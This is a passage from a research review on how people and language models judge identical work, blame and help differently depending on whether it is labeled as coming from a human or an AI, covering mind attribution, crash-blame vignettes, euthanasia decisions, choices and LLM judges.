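The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The increase remained when the team left out five capacities that the video mentioned, so participants weren't just repeating what they had heard. They may still have gone along with the video's general message to please the researchers. Even after the video, most emotional ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so the video did little to convince people that language models have feelings.

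Nine months later, the team found a similar effect in 604 new participants, who rated ten of the capacities. These participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who rated the capacities after using Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than people who rated them before. Using an unreliable system may therefore partly undo the video's effect, although the emotional ratings did not fall.

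Crediting the models with more of a mind didn't make people rely on them more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. In the first study, those who saw the companion video trusted language models' output less than those who saw the tool video. The machine video, however, made people somewhat more cautious. Those who saw it agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for participants overall.

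The participants had seen no new performance by a model, so the increase in ratings came from how the video described the technology. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that they attributed too much to language models, particularly emotional capacities. The increase doesn't prove they were mistaken, because nobody can say exactly what rating is correct for a language model.

Festor and colleagues' advice study provides another hint of this. Readers who saw the AI label on GPT-4's advice were asked whether its author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to those of the person seeking help. Their average rating was 3.23 out of 5, slightly toward agreement. This may describe the writing more than a belief about GPT-4, since an author can *seem* to share an emotion without having it. Still, it shows that people can find a human-like emotional life in text labeled as coming from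 an AI.

### Does visible reasoning make a model seem to have a mind?

Many chatbots now display some of their *chain of thought*, the text a model produces before its answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to credit models with minds. The text often describes considering a problem, doubting an assumption and changing course, much as a person might. It may misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and many products show only a summary. The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues didn't test it in an experiment.

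*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. In it, 234 people discussed a habit and an emotional problem with a chatbot. Before giving its advice, the chatbot showed one group a "thinking" panel about being supportive, showed another group a panel about relying on expertise, and showed a third group no panel. The supportive panel raised ratings of emotional responsiveness from 35 to 49 out of 100, and the expert panel raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Neither panel reliably changed how competent the chatbot seemed. At the end, the groups also didn't differ significantly in how strongly they believed chatbots have feelings or intelligence.

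So the panels changed people's impressions of one chatbot without detectably changing their beliefs about chatbots in general. But the panels Cox and colleagues used contained statements of purpose, such as an aim to offer expert guidance, rather than real reasoning. They also stayed on screen for five seconds, a pause that the third group didn't have, and several participants liked the chatbot better for seeming to take its time.

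Two other experiments bear on the claim less directly. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), 75% of participants who received a short rationale with an AI assistant's output noticed it, but the rationale had almost no effect on how intelligent they thought the assistant was. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing reasoning increased trust, but people can trust a calculator without thinking it has a mind. The longer explanations in that experiment were also condensed versions of the model's reasoning, written in the first person to sound like someone working things out. A direct test would show people the same answer with the model's real reasoning, with an equally long impersonal explanation, or after an equally long wait, and then ask what they think the model understands and feels.

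### Why feeling differs from understanding

The AI or human label matters most when the words leave the author's state of mind unclear. "You ate so healthily!" could be a joke or a mistake, and readers used the label to help decide which. A reply that correctly identifies why someone is upset leaves less doubt that its author recognized the problem, but even a good reply can't directly show that its author shares the feeling.

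This is also why it can be reasonable to doubt an AI's feelings without doubting its comprehension. Suppose someone writes about a friend who has moved away, and the reply says they seem more hurt by the silence since then than by the move itself. Readers can compare this with what the person wrote, and if the reading is perceptive, it is equally so whether the reply is labeled human or AI. One good reply may still be a lucky guess or a stock phrase, and philosophers dispute whether any program understands in a deeper sense, but neither is a reason to call the reading less accurate.

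When a person writes "I know how much that hurts", they have probably been hurt in a similar way. A language model trained on millions of such sentences could produce it whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence is much weaker evidence of feeling when it comes from a model. That justifies not crediting the model with the feeling, though it doesn't prove that the feeling is absent.

Care can also matter as a sign of future support. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (Perry, 2026) argues that people can use genuine empathy to judge how close someone is to them and whether that person will be there later. A reply that takes no effort is a poor guide to either. Perry's conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), reports experiments in which people found replies more empathic when they thought a human had put more effort into them. This would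 explain why people value the same words less when they come from an AI, even if they judge the words themselves correctly.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry's earlier work, objects that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is still valuable if the child doesn't recognize it, and people have often wrongly denied that animals have mental capacities. The objection is a good reason not to treat people's reluctance to credit AI with feelings as proof that it has none, but it offers no evidence that AI does feel, which would be needed to show that the reluctance is mistaken.

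An AI wrote every reply in Rubin and colleagues' nine studies, but some participants were told that a human had. If current language models feel nothing, the human label led those participants to credit the writer with feelings it didn't have.

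## Blame for the same harm done by a person or a machine

Blame depends partly on what people think was going on in someone's mind. A driver who saw a pedestrian and kept going deserves more blame than one who was blinded by the sun. Researchers test whether people hold machines to the same standard by running label experiments with a *vignette*, a short account of an accident or a decision that stays the same except for whether the agent is a person or a machine.

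Experimenters can easily change more than the agent. Liu and Du found that people blamed an automated driving system more than a human driver for a fatal crash. But Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that Liu and Du attributed the system's crash to a "malfunction" and the driver's to "inattentiveness", so the two groups may have been reacting to different failures.

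### Trial judges and a self-driving taxi

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, matched their vignettes more closely and gave them to 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. In the fault study, 531 judges from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking woman who had just glanced at her phone. A flash of light from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the self-driving car's sensors, and the taxi didn't brake. One company owned both kinds of taxi, and the vignette gave them similar accident rates. The judges divided responsibility between the woman and the company. In these states, a pedestrian who is more than half responsible receives no compensation.

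In the damages study, another 436 judges read about a man hit by a taxi in a crosswalk. Two years later he still had a stiff neck, severe headaches and numbness in one hand. The company had accepted full liability, and the two sides had already settled his medical bills and lost wages. The judges only had to decide how much he should get for pain and suffering.

| | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
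|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who would let the woman recover something | 67% | 51% |
| Average award to the man | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 of 172 | 21 of 167 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 of 172 | 15 of 167 |

The nine-point difference in fault equals about d = 0.37, somewhat larger than the average penalty for AI-labeled creative writing. It also mattered legally because it moved many judges past the halfway mark at which the woman gets paid.

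The difference in average damages is less clear, because a few huge awards can raise an average a lot and the typical judge awarded the same amount in both groups. The averages differed because fewer judges awarded nothing for the self-driving taxi and perhaps more awarded a million dollars. An analysis that limited the influence of the largest awards still found a significant difference (p = 0.007). About a fifth of the judges, a similar proportion in both groups, named no figure, many because they wanted more information.

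Even so, the damages study provides better evidence of bias. A judge could reasonably find the self-driving taxi more at fault, for example because its engineers had time to prepare for glare and a driver did not. But compensation for pain is supposed to depend on the injury, and both groups read the same description of it. Rachlinski and Wistrich consider whether judges imagined a harder impact from the self-driving taxi, since human drivers often brake at the last moment and the damages vignette didn't mention braking. That is possible, but a harder impact wouldn't make the same headaches hurt more. The judges may also have used the award to punish the company, which would be a separate legal error.

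The size of the gap also depended on who the human was. In Minnesota and Texas, where the human driver had a name, judges gave 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. They gave the self-driving taxi 52%, which was reliably higher than Brad's or DeShawn's share but not Bonnie's. The gap may also depend on the judges' politics. In the damages study, Republican judges awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000. Only 86 judges identified as Republicans, so this difference needs replication.

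Most label experiments use online volunteers, who have little reason to think hard and no special skill at the task. Judges are trained to separate how badly a defendant behaved from how badly a victim was hurt, but the label still affected their awards. They also decide real cases and write the rules that later courts follow, so even a modest bias could raise the cost of running self-driving cars. A trial, however, gives a judge far more information than a one-page story, including arguments from lawyers that the technology is safe. Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges explain their reasoning in written opinions, although in one of their earlier studies, asking judges for explanations did not reduce their reliance on misleading intuitions.

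### Language models blame the machine too

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same vignette to people and to language models. On a cold and windy day, a vehicle used by a supermarket chain swerves to avoid another that suddenly changes lanes. The supermarket vehicle goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. The researchers collected blame ratings on a 1-to-10 scale from 259 Chinese participants and from over 200 separate chats with each of two OpenAI models.

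| | Machine driver | Human driver | Gap | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |

GPT-4's gap in points was only about twice as large as people's. Its effect size was five times as large, but that exaggerates the difference in bias because a model's answers vary much less than people's. The vignette was new, so the models can't have memorized people's answers to it, though they may have learned a general attitude to driverless cars from human writing. Anger doesn't seem to explain the human result, since participants felt equally bad about both crashes.

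The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. In the human version, Chu and colleagues asked how much to blame the driver, without mentioning the driver's employer. In the machine version, they asked about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. Participants may have assigned more blame in the machine version because the question included a company.

Another of the team's studies suggests that this matters, at least for the models. It described four accidents that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree, and asked about the driver or the car alone. GPT-3.5 rated the driverless car less responsible than the human driver in all four, and GPT-4 did so in two. In their explanations, the models often assigned some of the responsibility to the car's developers. Both models still rated the car's actions as more harmful than the driver's. The team collected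 these answers in 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

### Decisions to end life support

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues studied deliberate decisions rather than accidents in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Across eight experiments, 5,837 participants rated their approval of a decision on a seven-point scale. Disapproval isn't quite the same as blame, since someone can disapprove of a decision without thinking badly of whoever made it.

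In the basic vignette, set in 2051, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. Either a senior physician or an advanced AI concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, then turns off his life support or keeps it on. Approval of turning it off was higher for the physician than for the AI, by 0.76 points among English-speaking participants and 0.52 points among Czech participants. Neither group's approval of keeping it on differed reliably between the physician and the AI.

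In three more experiments, one agent recommended turning off life support and another made the decision. Approval was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. One of these experiments also asked about keeping life support on, and approval again did not depend on who was involved. So participants were not simply objecting to machines in medicine.

One explanation is that people prefer the cautious choice. Turning off life support can't be undone, while keeping it on leaves time to discover that the prognosis was wrong. People who trust a machine's prognosis less therefore have a reason to object to turning life support off but not to keeping it on. A further experiment partly supports this explanation. When the vignette described the doctor as precise and admired by colleagues, the gap for turning off life support shrank to 0.15 points, a gap that could be due to chance.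 But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping it on, which the explanation doesn't predict.

The researchers also found that participants approved slightly more when the AI used a method it could explain (by 0.21 points) and when it had been right more often in the past. This experiment had no human doctor, so it doesn't show whether people would expect the same of one.

In another experiment, a dying patient who was conscious and suffocating asked for help. According to the paper's abstract, the gap disappeared in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator on request. But in the detailed results, participants still approved less of a robot than of a person giving a lethal drug, and the gap lost statistical significance only for removing the respirator. The estimated gap for removing the respirator was still 0.29 points, and its interval, from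 −0.11 to 0.70, easily includes the average gap of 0.43 across all the procedures tested. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people stop caring whether a person or a robot acts when the patient requests it.

Laakasuo and colleagues call the whole series exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. They know of no theory that predicts which decisions people will judge differently when a machine makes them.

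### Where the gap closes or reverses

A study by Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff University suggests that blame depends on what people expect machines to be good at. They showed 206 British participants six road incidents and said that the human driver or autonomous system had an "impeccable safety record". Participants blamed the system more in five of the six, though not when the car narrowly missed and nobody was harmed. They blamed the human more in the sixth, in which pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus. A human driver should know that people who get off a bus may cross the road.

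The team then wrote two versions of four incidents, one with a clear warning and one without. In one incident, the pedestrian either looks both ways at the curb before stepping out, which gives a warning, or faces away from the road and steps backward into it. The 200 participants tended to blame the human more when there was a warning and the system more when there was none. They seem to have expected people to anticipate danger and machines to react quickly. The evidence for this reversal is modest (p = 0.032), but a general dislike of machines wouldn't explain it.

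In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested how more information about a crash affects blame. Their 2,647 participants read about a taxi driver or a self-driving car that hit another car at a busy intersection, with no clear indication of what went wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the self-driving car an average of 64.0 points of blame and the human 59.8, a small difference (d = 0.16). They then learned whether the driver or car had wanted or intended the crash, could have foreseen it, had tried to prevent it, and was good at driving. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference disappeared.

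This suggests that people had made different assumptions about humans and machines where the story left out details. But some participants learned that the driver or car had crashed on purpose, which could easily have changed their judgments enough to hide a four-point effect of the label.

Three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) also found no difference. Their 628 participants judged driving, medical and military cases in which a person and a machine acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and to the same extent whether it was the person or the machine. The sample might have been too small to detect a difference as small as the one at the intersection.

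People can even blame a machine less than a person for the same act. Laakasuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Malle and colleagues about an order to launch a missile that might harm bystanders. People blamed a human pilot more for disobeying the order than for obeying it, but blamed an AI drone about equally for either. As a result, they blamed the drone less than the pilot for disobeying.

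### When a person and a machine share the task

Many cars already divide the driving between a person and a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the person monitors it, while with Toyota's Guardian, the person drives and the machine can step in. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and Levine ran five studies of such cars, each with a main driver and a backup.

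In some vignettes, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup, and their blame did not reliably differ between a human and a machine. In other vignettes, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, although both had made a mistake.

The human consistently received more blame than the machine, but the size of the gap varied. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in the first two studies, 3.6 when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and 10.7 when the story looked like a newspaper article. When the team repeated the newspaper study with 2,000 people chosen to represent the American public, the gap was 2.6 points.

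The machine also received less blame for identical behavior when a human was present. Participants gave a machine that drove into a pedestrian 68 points of blame when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a person. Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers when the human and the machine both fail. This is consistent with the judges' harshness toward the self-driving taxi, which had no human driver to share the blame.

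*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in office work. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a bank employee processed loans with either an AI or another person. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't make clear who had caused it. Participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when asked to imagine being the employee, although people tend to excuse themselves.

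The researchers think this happens because people see AI as having less freedom to choose. Their mediation analysis supports the idea, but it has the same weakness as the analyses of authenticity and creative writing, because the researchers did not assign participants' beliefs about the AI's freedom. The studies were not preregistered, and all concerned bank loans. Participants may reasonably have assumed that the employee was supposed to check the AI's work. That assumption would be unfair to an employee who had no time to check the work or no power to overrule the AI.

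People may also blame parties other than the employee or driver. In the study by Stojilović and colleagues, participants first judged the crash at the intersection, then rated how much everyone else connected with it was to blame. They gave the taxi company 68 points when its car drove itself and 35 when a person drove. They gave the self-driving car's programmer 71 and its manufacturer 66, but the human driver's instructor only 21. Because participants rated each party separately, they could blame the company more without blaming the car less. They also blamed the injured victim slightly more when the other car was autonomous.

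### Could a machine deserve more blame?

At least three differences between people and machines might justify unequal blame. A single software fault can repeat across a whole fleet, the maker may have had a better chance to foresee the harm, and nobody can punish a machine. If a vignette lets readers make reasonable assumptions about these differences, unequal blame doesn't show that they are biased. The table shows how four of the driving vignettes handled these differences.

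| Vignette | Fault repeated across a fleet | Chance to foresee the harm | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and the taxi | Not mentioned, but equal accident rates | Same flash of light; nothing on the maker's testing | Same taxi company |
| Supermarket vehicle | Not mentioned | Same sudden lane change; nothing on the maker's testing | Manufacturer included only for the machine |
| Cardiff road incidents | Not mentioned, but equally good safety records | Same warning on the road; nothing on the maker's testing | The driver or the driving system |
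| Crash at the intersection | Not among the five facts supplied | Stated for the driver or car, but not for the maker | Each party rated separately |

A driver dazzled by a mirrored building makes one mistake, but if software misreads the same flash, every car that runs it may fail at that corner on every sunny afternoon. The fleet doesn't necessarily hurt more people overall, because the judges read that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. But correcting one program could prevent many crashes, so there is good reason to put pressure on whoever can correct it. Someone might also take one car's failure as a sign that other AI systems are unsafe, but that is a judgment about risk, not about who deserves blame for this crash.

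None of these vignettes specifies whether other cars share the fault, so they can't show how much a shared fault matters to people. Researchers could test this by giving human drivers a shared fault too, such as one caused by a training manual that teaches thousands of them the wrong response to glare. If repetition is what concerns people, they should blame the manual's publisher about as much as the software's maker.

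Foresight is a stronger reason for unequal blame. A driver has a second to react to a flash of light, while engineers have months to think about mirrored buildings and test their sensors. If they didn't, they are more at fault than the driver. The judges were told that the flash was sudden but nothing about testing, so a judge could have suspected poor engineering. But the company they were judging ran the taxis and may not have designed the software. Stojilović and colleagues did state whether the car could have foreseen the crash, but that is different from whether its maker could have. Participants in their study blamed programmers and manufacturers heavily, which suggests that they cared about the maker's part in the crash.

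A machine can't be punished, which is a reason to blame it less and the people behind it more. That fits the extra blame for the bank employee and for the self-driving car's company, but it can't explain why anyone would blame the machine itself more than a person. It also can't explain the judges' decisions, since the same taxi company would pay in either case. It's also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and Levine suggest that people may want someone at the company to be punished, or may only be naming a cause, as when they say a forest fire is to blame for forcing residents from their homes.

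All three reasons concern how badly someone behaved or how to prevent future accidents. They might justify a higher share of fault, a recall or a fine, but not giving the man in the crosswalk more compensation for the same headaches.

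## Choices and effort when people believe an AI is involved

People may treat the source differently when they have to act than when they only give a rating, because turning down help, paying for a story's ending or spending longer on a task means giving something up.

### Choosing a person but preferring the machine's reply

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would comfort them. In the first of four studies, each person imagined 20 painful events, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. After each one, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read and rated a sympathetic reply from that source. The labels were accurate. Student research assistants wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT wrote the others.

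| Study | Participants | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined events | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined events, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined events, better human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The preference for people was reliable in every study, but mild. In the first study, 61% of participants chose the human deck more often than the AI deck, and 25% did the opposite. The AI's higher ratings can't be attributed to its label, because the two sources wrote different replies. Identical replies tend to get lower empathy ratings when they are labeled as AI, so ChatGPT probably got higher ratings despite its label.

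The choices and the ratings conflict less than they seem to. Participants chose a source before they saw its reply, so they had to go by what they expected. In the fourth study, they described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each before receiving any replies. In the other studies, they could have learned that they liked the AI's replies and switched to it. The published choice rates are averages over all the trials, which could hide such a shift if it was gradual.

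Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale in the first study. This fits poorly with the theory that people value human empathy because it takes more effort. However, participants who saw relatively more effort in the human replies chose them slightly more often. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person.

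### Contributing a slogan

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested whether an AI label makes people less willing to contribute something themselves. In early 2025 they surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Everyone rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told some participants that the slogans came from a marketing professional and told the rest that they came from AI marketing software. At the end, they invited participants to add a slogan of their own, and about a quarter did.

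| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the author to write a creative slogan (1–5) | −0.48* | −0.31* | −0.38* |
| Creativity of the slogans (1–5) | −0.06 | −0.11* | −0.09* |
| Change in how meaningful the task felt (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09* |
| Share who added a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.4* | −3.4* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

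The combined drop of 3.4 points means about 13% fewer people contributed. Nikolova and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the Dutch sample, but the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance. The American estimate is compatible with anything from a six-point drop to a five-point rise.

The label affected opinions of the author much more than behavior. It lowered trust in the author's creative ability by 0.37 standard deviations, ratings of the slogans by 0.11, and contributions by about 0.08. Some participants may have contributed less because they assumed the software could produce all the slogans the campaign needed, and others because they felt the task mattered less. The study can't distinguish between these reasons.

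Nikolova and colleagues also describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which 654 Americans read a short story by GPT-4. Participants who thought ChatGPT had written it rated it as less authentic and creative than those who thought a person had. But they spent as long reading it and, with real money at stake, were willing to pay as much for the ending. Some participants agreed to do a typing task to read the ending. Among them, those who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words. The difference may reflect who chose to do the task rather than how the label affected their effort.

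In an 800-person experiment by Millet and colleagues, by contrast, the AI label made participants less willing to buy a poster. The purchase was hypothetical, so it was closer to a rating than to a real choice.

### Working for a human teacher

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, studied how hard people work after receiving feedback. They gave 148 people with little or no programming experience an online tutorial on making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, following the same instructions for everyone. One group received it after five seconds with an AI label, and another after a minute with the same label. A third group also waited a minute, but their feedback was presented as the work of a human teaching assistant.

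People usually take longer than AI to reply, so researchers who ignore this delay could mistake the effect of waiting for the effect of a label. In this experiment, waiting a minute for AI feedback led participants to write more complex programs than getting it at once (d = 0.55). The wait had no detectable effect on how long they worked.

Of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group, 27 believed the label or were unsure. They spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds in the group that waited for AI feedback (d = 0.61). The difference missed the significance threshold of 0.01 that the team had set in advance (p = 0.013). Yet the two groups rated the feedback similarly for helpfulness, at 4.44 and 4.21 out of 5.

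The other 23 people didn't believe that a human had written the feedback. They spent less time on the tutorial than people who knew they were getting AI feedback (d = 0.70) and wrote less complex code (d = 0.77). Morris and Maes warn that labeling AI feedback as human can backfire when people don't believe the label, perhaps because they feel deceived. This could affect teachers who use AI to write comments and sign them as their own.

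Both comparisons are flawed because the team split the teaching-assistant group by belief but couldn't split the AI group the same way, even though some of its members would also have doubted a human label. If doubters are generally less interested in such tasks, believers would work harder than the AI group on average, and doubters less hard, even if the label had no effect. Believers and doubters had similar programming experience and attitudes to AI beforehand. But the team asked about belief only at the end, when people who had been bored might have been more willing to say the feedback was fake.

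A safer comparison includes everyone in the teaching-assistant group. Morris and Maes don't report one for time spent, but the average of the two subgroup effect sizes, weighted by subgroup size, is roughly zero. The human label therefore seems to have made little overall difference to how long people worked. MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Same Feedback, Different Source*, overstates these results when it says that people who receive AI feedback "invest significantly less effort". To test the warning about backfiring, researchers would need to randomly assign people to either a more believable or a less believable human label.

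In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) used the opposite deception, presenting a human tutor as an AI. Twenty-seven computer science students had two tutoring sessions by text chat, one supposedly with a person and one supposedly with an AI, but the same human tutor ran both. Students reported a somewhat stronger connection with the "human" tutor (median score 19 out of 24, versus 16 for the "AI"). None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

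In interviews, 14 of the students said they had treated the two tutors alike. Nine said they had been more sociable with the human. Seven had given the AI fuller explanations because they expected a person to fill in the gaps, while three had done the reverse. Five felt more pressure with the human tutor, which pushed one student to try harder and made another reluctant to ask too many questions.

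These are students' own accounts rather than counts of what they typed. The team never checked whether students believed the labels, and several thought the human tutor sounded like an AI. Still, the interviews suggest that labels could matter more in conversation than in most experiments, because a tutor responds to what a student writes, while a story stays the same whatever its readers believe. If the label changes the student's questions, it can also change the quality of the help.

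### Which kinds of behavior change

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, covered a much wider range of behavior. They reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a person or a machine that performed equally well, and combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. The machines included robots, virtual characters and chatbots. The table gives some results as *g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples. Negative numbers mean lower scores with a machine.

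| Response | Pooled effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the partner's competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Rating of the partner's likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Helpful or generous behavior | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as acting morally or feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Trust shown by relying on the partner or taking a risk | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
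| Sharing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Performance on the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

On average, people rated machines as less competent than other people but relied on them about as much, and did their own tasks equally well with either. These averages come from partly different sets of studies, so they don't show that the same people rated machines lower and then relied on them just as much. But they suggest that a lower competence rating is weak evidence that people will rely on a machine less.

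The largest difference in behavior was in generosity. For example, people shared less with machines in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money. This is hardly evidence of bias, because a machine has no use for the money. Someone can keep it all and still judge the machine's abilities accurately.

Many of the machines also looked different from the people, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the label. The gap in rated competence was −0.61 in studies where appearance differed and −0.17 where it was the same, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024 and found none with generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the studies involved a single meeting in a laboratory or online, so people might behave differently toward a chatbot they use every day.

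### When people prefer the AI

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues used a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to explain why some studies find algorithm aversion and others find algorithm appreciation. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. People preferred the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and a human otherwise (d = −0.50).

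According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for tasks such as detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, but they want a person for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures below leave out eight extreme results, and positive numbers mean people favored the AI.

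| | Individual attention unnecessary | Individual attention needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The −0.43 is more informative than the unsurprising finding that people prefer whichever source they consider more capable. It shows that people often want a human even for tasks they think an AI does better. Qin and colleagues also sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but those categories did not identify when people would reliably prefer AI.

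The framework describes averages better than it predicts particular cases. Even where both conditions for preferring AI held, the researchers estimated that 80% of effects in comparable studies would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would favor the human. The articles also date from 2000 to 2022, and people may now consider AI more capable at many of the same tasks, which would change the framework's predictions for those tasks.

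### Do ratings predict behavior?

Ratings do not reliably predict behavior, and they can overstate or understate how much people favor the human. When people choose between sources, they may favor the human more than their ratings suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found this for forecasts, and Wenger and colleagues later found it for empathy. Across many studies, Qin and colleagues similarly found that people's stated attitudes were more favorable to AI than their behavior was.

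When people already have the work in front of them, however, its source may affect what they do less than their ratings suggest. Readers in Abel and Johnson's study rated the AI-labeled story lower but would pay just as much to finish it. One possible reason is that people choosing a source must rely on what they expect from it, whereas someone halfway through a story already knows whether they want to read on. Researchers could test this by letting some participants choose a source and assigning one to the others, then comparing both groups' ratings with how much they use the work.

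Telling people they are dealing with an AI can matter a lot when they are free to leave. In a field experiment that Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, chatbots and employees made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbots sold as well as skilled employees when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, but revealing this at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%.

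Such a large effect may not be typical. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average aversion to AI was small (d = −0.21). It was smaller in studies that more closely resembled real life, and it has weakened over time, particularly in judgments of competence and performance. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how much consumers resist AI, although an average across many products doesn't rule out a strong reaction to a chatbot that sells loans by phone.

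## Language models as judges of labeled work

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores a piece of work or picks the better of two. AI developers use them to compare models because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Other organizations use them to grade essays, screen job applicants and review code. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports that leading economics journals began using an AI tool called Refine in 2026 to check papers before publication.

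Language models used as judges often receive clues about a work's source, such as a file name or a disclosure statement. These clues will become more common because European Union law now requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated output. A teacher who marks down AI-labeled essays affects one class, but a single model with the same bias could grade the essays of a whole state. In another setting, language models have already blamed driverless cars more than human drivers for the same crash.

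### The Queneau experiment

Haverals and Martin asked people and language models to choose which of two texts better matched a given style. Their study, first released in 2025 and revised in September 2026, uses *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells one dull story in 99 ways. In the story, a passenger has an argument on a bus and later gets advice from a friend about clothes. The researchers took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney monologue and a science fiction story. They then asked GPT-4 to rewrite the plainest version in each of the 30 styles. For each style, judges compared the version from Wright's translation with GPT-4's.

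Each of the 556 people judged five styles in one condition. Thirteen language models made the same comparisons, three times each. In a follow-up, 14 models each wrote all 30 styles, and each model judged all the models' texts, including its own, against Queneau's. The table shows how often judges chose the AI text.

| Judges | Blind | Honest labels | Swapped labels | Label effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
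| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models, follow-up | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

The label effect is the swapped figure minus the honest one, which is 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 points for people and 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 points for the 13 models. As in Zhu and colleagues' study, each effect combines one text's gain with the other's loss. Averaging the honest and swapped figures cancels out the labels and gives about 55% for people and 47% for models, close to their blind choices.

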